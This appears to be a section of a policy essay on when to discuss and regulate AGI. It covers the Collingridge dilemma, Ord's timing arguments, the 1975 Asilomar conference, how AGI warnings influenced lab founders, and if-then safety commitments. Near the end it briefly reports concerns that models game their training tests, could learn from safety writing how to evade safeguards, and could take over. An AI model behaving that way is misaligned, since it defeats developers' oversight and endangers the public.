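Hanson's concern about acting too early and Christiano's concern about acting too late are the two parts of what David Collingridge (1980), in *The social control of technology*, called the dilemma of control. While a technology is new, people could easily change it but can't foresee its harmful effects. By the time they can see the effects, the technology has become part of the economy and is hard to change. In Collingridge's example, it would have been easy in 1908 to change how people built and used cars, but nobody could have predicted the air pollution they would cause.

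*Social Control of Technological Risks* compares the dilemma with several decades of experience and finds it too pessimistic if taken literally to mean that nobody can ever control a new technology in time. Some new technologies do harm in familiar ways. For example, regulators did not need to understand every new engine to limit its exhaust fumes. Nuclear power and aviation have dangers that are harder to predict, but they depend on a fairly small number of trained organisations, which can build in several layers of protection.

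Technologies have been harder to control when scientists discovered an entirely new kind of harm, when the harm depended on how people chose to use the technology, or when the technology had no precise definition. The article puts AI in this last group. Rules for such a broad category can easily cover harmless uses and miss dangerous ones.

An AGI would probably be easier to control during training than after its weights became public. Training one, like running a nuclear plant, would need large sites and a few expert organisations. After release, the danger would depend on what millions of people did with the weights, and regulators would have far more to watch. This is a reason to discuss safety while training still needs large data centres, even if people know less about the risks than they would like.

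Collingridge's remedy was to make decisions that are flexible and easy to reverse, rather than to try to predict better. With an AGI, a developer could do this by keeping the weights on its own servers, and a legislature could do it by letting a regulator update technical thresholds without a new law.

### Which work should come first?

Different parts of the discussion may be best held at different times. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, analysed this in a 2014 essay for the Global Priorities Project, beginning with a reason for delay that he called nearsightedness. The further away a danger is, the more likely people are to work on the wrong problem, or on one that others would have solved anyway. He therefore thought that specific research done in 2014 might well be worth less than a tenth of the same research done later.

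Other kinds of work are worth more when people do them early:

- setting a course, because a movement heading in the wrong direction wastes more effort the longer it continues;
- improving skills and organisations, because people then have longer to benefit from them;
- growth, because an hour spent recruiting others might produce a hundred hours of work later.

Ord suggested that such work might be worth ten times as much if people did it early. He also considered what he called serial depth, meaning that some tasks have stages that people can't do at the same time. Builders must finish one storey of a skyscraper before starting the next, however many workers they hire. Ord was least certain about how much this matters for research.

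The timing of the discussion matters for legislation because the steps happen in order. The public argues about what a law should say, a parliament agrees on it, and then a regulator writes detailed guidance, hires inspectors and begins enforcing it. Rules therefore need a longer head start than a research project that can speed up by adding people or computers.

When Ord wrote his essay, experts put the median date for human-level AI at 2040 or later. He therefore recommended spending the next decade mainly on growth and preparation, and more of the following decades on specific research. That decade is over, and many researchers now expect AGI much sooner than they did then, so even his argument for delaying specific research now supports doing it.

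Ord's *Broad Timelines* says more about how to plan when nobody knows the date. He considers AI that could take over the world if it had the wrong aims and that doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress. His median date for it is 2038, but his 80% range runs from three years to a hundred. He doubts that anyone will settle the date before the AI is nearly here, so a government that waits for certainty will be left with the crudest responses. He also argues that officials shouldn't pick whichever credible date suits them, which he compares to a mayor hearing that a nearby volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carrying on as if it won't.

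Ord wants governments to give extra weight to the possibility that AGI arrives early, because they would be least prepared then. But he also defends work that takes years to produce results, such as training students or founding a field. He shares Hanson's worry about false alarms. If people remember a warning as a prediction for 2027, they may dismiss the whole concern in 2028. Giving a range of dates would reduce this problem, though journalists and politicians tend to remember a single year.

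### Asilomar, 1975

Molecular biologists once discussed a technology's safety before it spread widely. By 1973 they could cut DNA from one organism and join it to DNA from another. In July 1974 Paul Berg, who had done some of the first such work, and ten colleagues asked scientists everywhere to postpone the experiments that most worried the group. These included giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics and inserting DNA from viruses that cause tumours in animals.

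About 140 people met at Asilomar in California in February 1975. They matched precautions to the estimated danger of each kind of experiment. Riskier experiments would need more secure laboratories and weakened bacteria that couldn't survive outside, and scientists would postpone the most dangerous ones. The US National Institutes of Health turned these ideas into guidelines in 1976 and relaxed them over the following years as evidence of safety accumulated.

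When the biologists discussed safety, they had a working method and could describe particular experiments, but few laboratories used the method and no industry depended on it yet. Genentech, the first company built on it, was founded in 1976. The discussion therefore fell between Collingridge's early stage, when a technology's effects are hard to predict, and his late stage, when the technology is hard to control.

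*Social Control of Technological Risks* explains why control was unusually easy. Public agencies funded most of the research, so they could set conditions. The researchers belonged to small networks where people knew one another and could argue about the details without much public pressure.

Most of these conditions don't hold for AI. Private companies pay for the largest training runs, so no public funder can make safety a condition of the money. The companies compete for an enormous market and employ thousands of researchers in several countries, and some of the companies can't legally buy one another's products. The 1974 pause was also short and applied only to certain experiments, while AI developers disagree about which training runs are dangerous.

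Containing an AI is also harder. The biologists could weaken the bacteria and still learn what they wanted to know, but weakening an AGI tends to remove what makes it valuable.

Others have tried to repeat Asilomar. In January 2017 AI researchers met there and agreed on 23 principles, one of which was that developers should cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety. In March 2023 an open letter called for laboratories to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it, but no leading company announced a pause.

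Private funding is probably the most important difference, because it let companies ignore the letter. A government could make up for this with a licensing law or control of computing power, but it would have to force companies to comply, whereas the biologists' funders could make compliance a condition of their grants.

Asilomar is good evidence that experts can agree to pause, but weaker evidence that their agreement prevented a disaster. No catastrophe followed, perhaps because the experiments were never very dangerous. *Social Control of Technological Risks* accepts that the scientists may have managed the risk well or simply been lucky.

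### Did the warnings speed up development?

Talking about AGI early may have done harm by persuading people to build it. According to Alton's *The end is nigh*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, later one of the best-known critics of AGI development, helped introduce DeepMind's founders to their first funder. Hagey (2025), in *How Peter Thiel’s Relationship With Eliezer Yudkowsky Launched the AI Revolution*, identifies the funder as Peter Thiel and says Yudkowsky also inspired one of the founders. But Yudkowsky at first wanted to hasten superhuman intelligence, so his early influence did not come only from warning about AGI.

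The link is clearer for OpenAI. On 25 May 2015, Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that he had been thinking about whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and that the answer was "almost definitely not" (Internal Tech Emails, *Elon Musk and OpenAI*). If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. Altman used the argument that nobody can hold AGI back to conclude that he should start another company to build it.

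A month later Altman proposed a laboratory that would create the first general AI and treat safety as "a first-class requirement". Internal Tech Emails' *Sam Altman emails Elon Musk* shows that he also wanted to delay a letter on regulation until the laboratory was under way. That November he planned to require the board's consent before releasing any technology that might endanger humanity, according to an email OpenAI published. Alton reports that Altman later called Yudkowsky "critical in the decision" to start OpenAI.

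The same thing happened when several OpenAI employees left, partly over safety, and founded Anthropic in 2021. People who thought AGI was dangerous and unavoidable had now helped create three leading AGI developers. If each developer has some chance of deploying a dangerous system, adding cautious developers can still raise the total risk. But they could lower it if they replaced reckless developers or found safety methods that others adopted.

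These emails and interviews are good evidence that the warnings influenced the founders, but they don't show how much sooner AGI will arrive as a result. Fortune (2025) quotes Altman recalling that in 2014 people were afraid even to talk to him about an AGI effort, so a few believers may have made a large difference then. But neural networks had made striking progress in recognising images by 2012, and Google bought DeepMind in 2014 and published the Transformer in 2017. Large companies would probably have invested heavily in AI without the warnings, though perhaps a few years later.

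This was a better reason for silence in 2014 than it is now. Governments and investors already know that AGI might be possible and valuable, so another discussion of its dangers is unlikely to attract many new builders. The founders of OpenAI had also heard both that AGI was dangerous and that nobody could stop it. People who discuss the dangers today can avoid overstating the second claim.

### Commitments that depend on a measurement

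Developers can also agree in advance on precautions that they will take only if a test shows they are necessary. Holden Karnofsky, who later joined Anthropic, explained such promises in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). A company might promise that if a model can guide a novice through making a weapon of mass destruction, it will not release the model until users have no easy way to get that help. If the safeguards are not ready, the company would delay deployment or even further development.

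This reduces the disagreement about timing because nobody has to predict a date. People who think the ability is decades away can accept the promise because it requires almost nothing of them until then, and people who expect the ability next year get a plan before it arrives. Anthropic published the first well-known policy of this kind in 2023, and 16 companies promised in May 2024 to set similar thresholds.

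Rohin Shah, who now leads Google DeepMind's work on AGI safety, has doubts about firm promises. He told Robert Wiblin in an interview recorded in December 2025 that researchers keep changing their minds about what is safest. A few years earlier, many wanted to train models on more writing about AI safety so they could help with safety research. Many now prefer to remove such texts, partly because a model with bad aims could learn from them how to avoid the safeguards. A company that had promised to include them would now have to break its promise or make its models less safe.

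A promise can also fail because its conditions are vague or because the company changes it. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped an earlier promise that, whatever its rivals did, it would stop training more capable models if its safeguards were not ready. It argued that a pause by one careful company could leave less careful ones ahead. This is the "someone else will" argument again, and the company used it to justify weakening a commitment it had made before it faced the decision.

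Anthropic's policy still has a threshold for AI that greatly speeds up AI progress, which applies whether the company observes the speed-up or only expects it. On 10 November 2026 the company said in its amended S-1 securities filing that it had met this threshold, "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". It said it had not relied on its observations of current models. METR had published its assessment five days earlier and also judged that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the speed-up.

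The announcement led to no public pause. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5.2 the day before. The company went public nine days later and kept publishing mathematical results from its internal models. It may have taken precautions that outsiders can't see. The first half of the commitment worked fairly well, since the company declared the threshold met before it thought current models had reached it. The second half had little visible effect on how fast the company worked.

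OpenAI's pause in August over Astra's cyber abilities was more encouraging. The cyber threshold concerned a specific danger that engineers could reduce within weeks. Faster AI research has no such simple remedy, and slowing down would mean giving up the advantage that the research threshold measures.

If-then commitments are therefore useful for deciding early what counts as a warning. To make a company act on the warning when that is expensive, someone outside the company probably has to check the measurement and enforce the response. Legislators could write the check and the enforcement into law before anyone reaches the threshold. The 18 months before most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect would then matter less.

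### What the optimists of 2019 say now

Hanson's forecast that AGI was at least a century away looks less plausible now. Ord compares approaching AGI to climbing into a cloud, where it is hard to say exactly when one is inside, and he thinks it is "already getting a bit misty". OpenAI's president believes his company has already reached AGI. Even if he is wrong, AGI can hardly be as remote now as nuclear war was in the year 1000.

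Christiano has become much more worried. In November 2026 he told an audience in Toronto that he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", according to *'Sock puppets'* (Forbes Australia, 2026). His 10% figure from 2019 measured lost value from one kind of failure, so the two are not directly comparable. But he had said that evidence from stronger systems would change his views, and he now thinks models are learning to game the tests developers use to train them.

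Shah remained fairly optimistic when he spoke to Wiblin in December 2025. He thought catastrophic failure was plausible but that no argument showed it was the likely result. He still expected to see most problems coming, because models improve fairly smoothly, though he accepted that a model's tendency to misbehave can change a lot between versions.

In 2019 he told AI Impacts that studying how AI researchers handle problems could change his mind about whether they would fix them. He has since seen this from inside a large company, and says developers care about safety but can make only a few changes at a time, because altering one part of a model like Google's Gemini often has unexpected effects on other parts. That is a reason to tell developers about a problem well before they have to fix it.

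Shah is more worried about governance than about technical research. If AI speeds up work on making models more capable, he expects it to speed up safety research almost as much, since the two need similar skills. Governance needs different skills, and he suspects the people who do it will be less willing to hand their work to AI. If he is right, safety researchers could use better AI to make up for some of a late start, but lawmakers could not.
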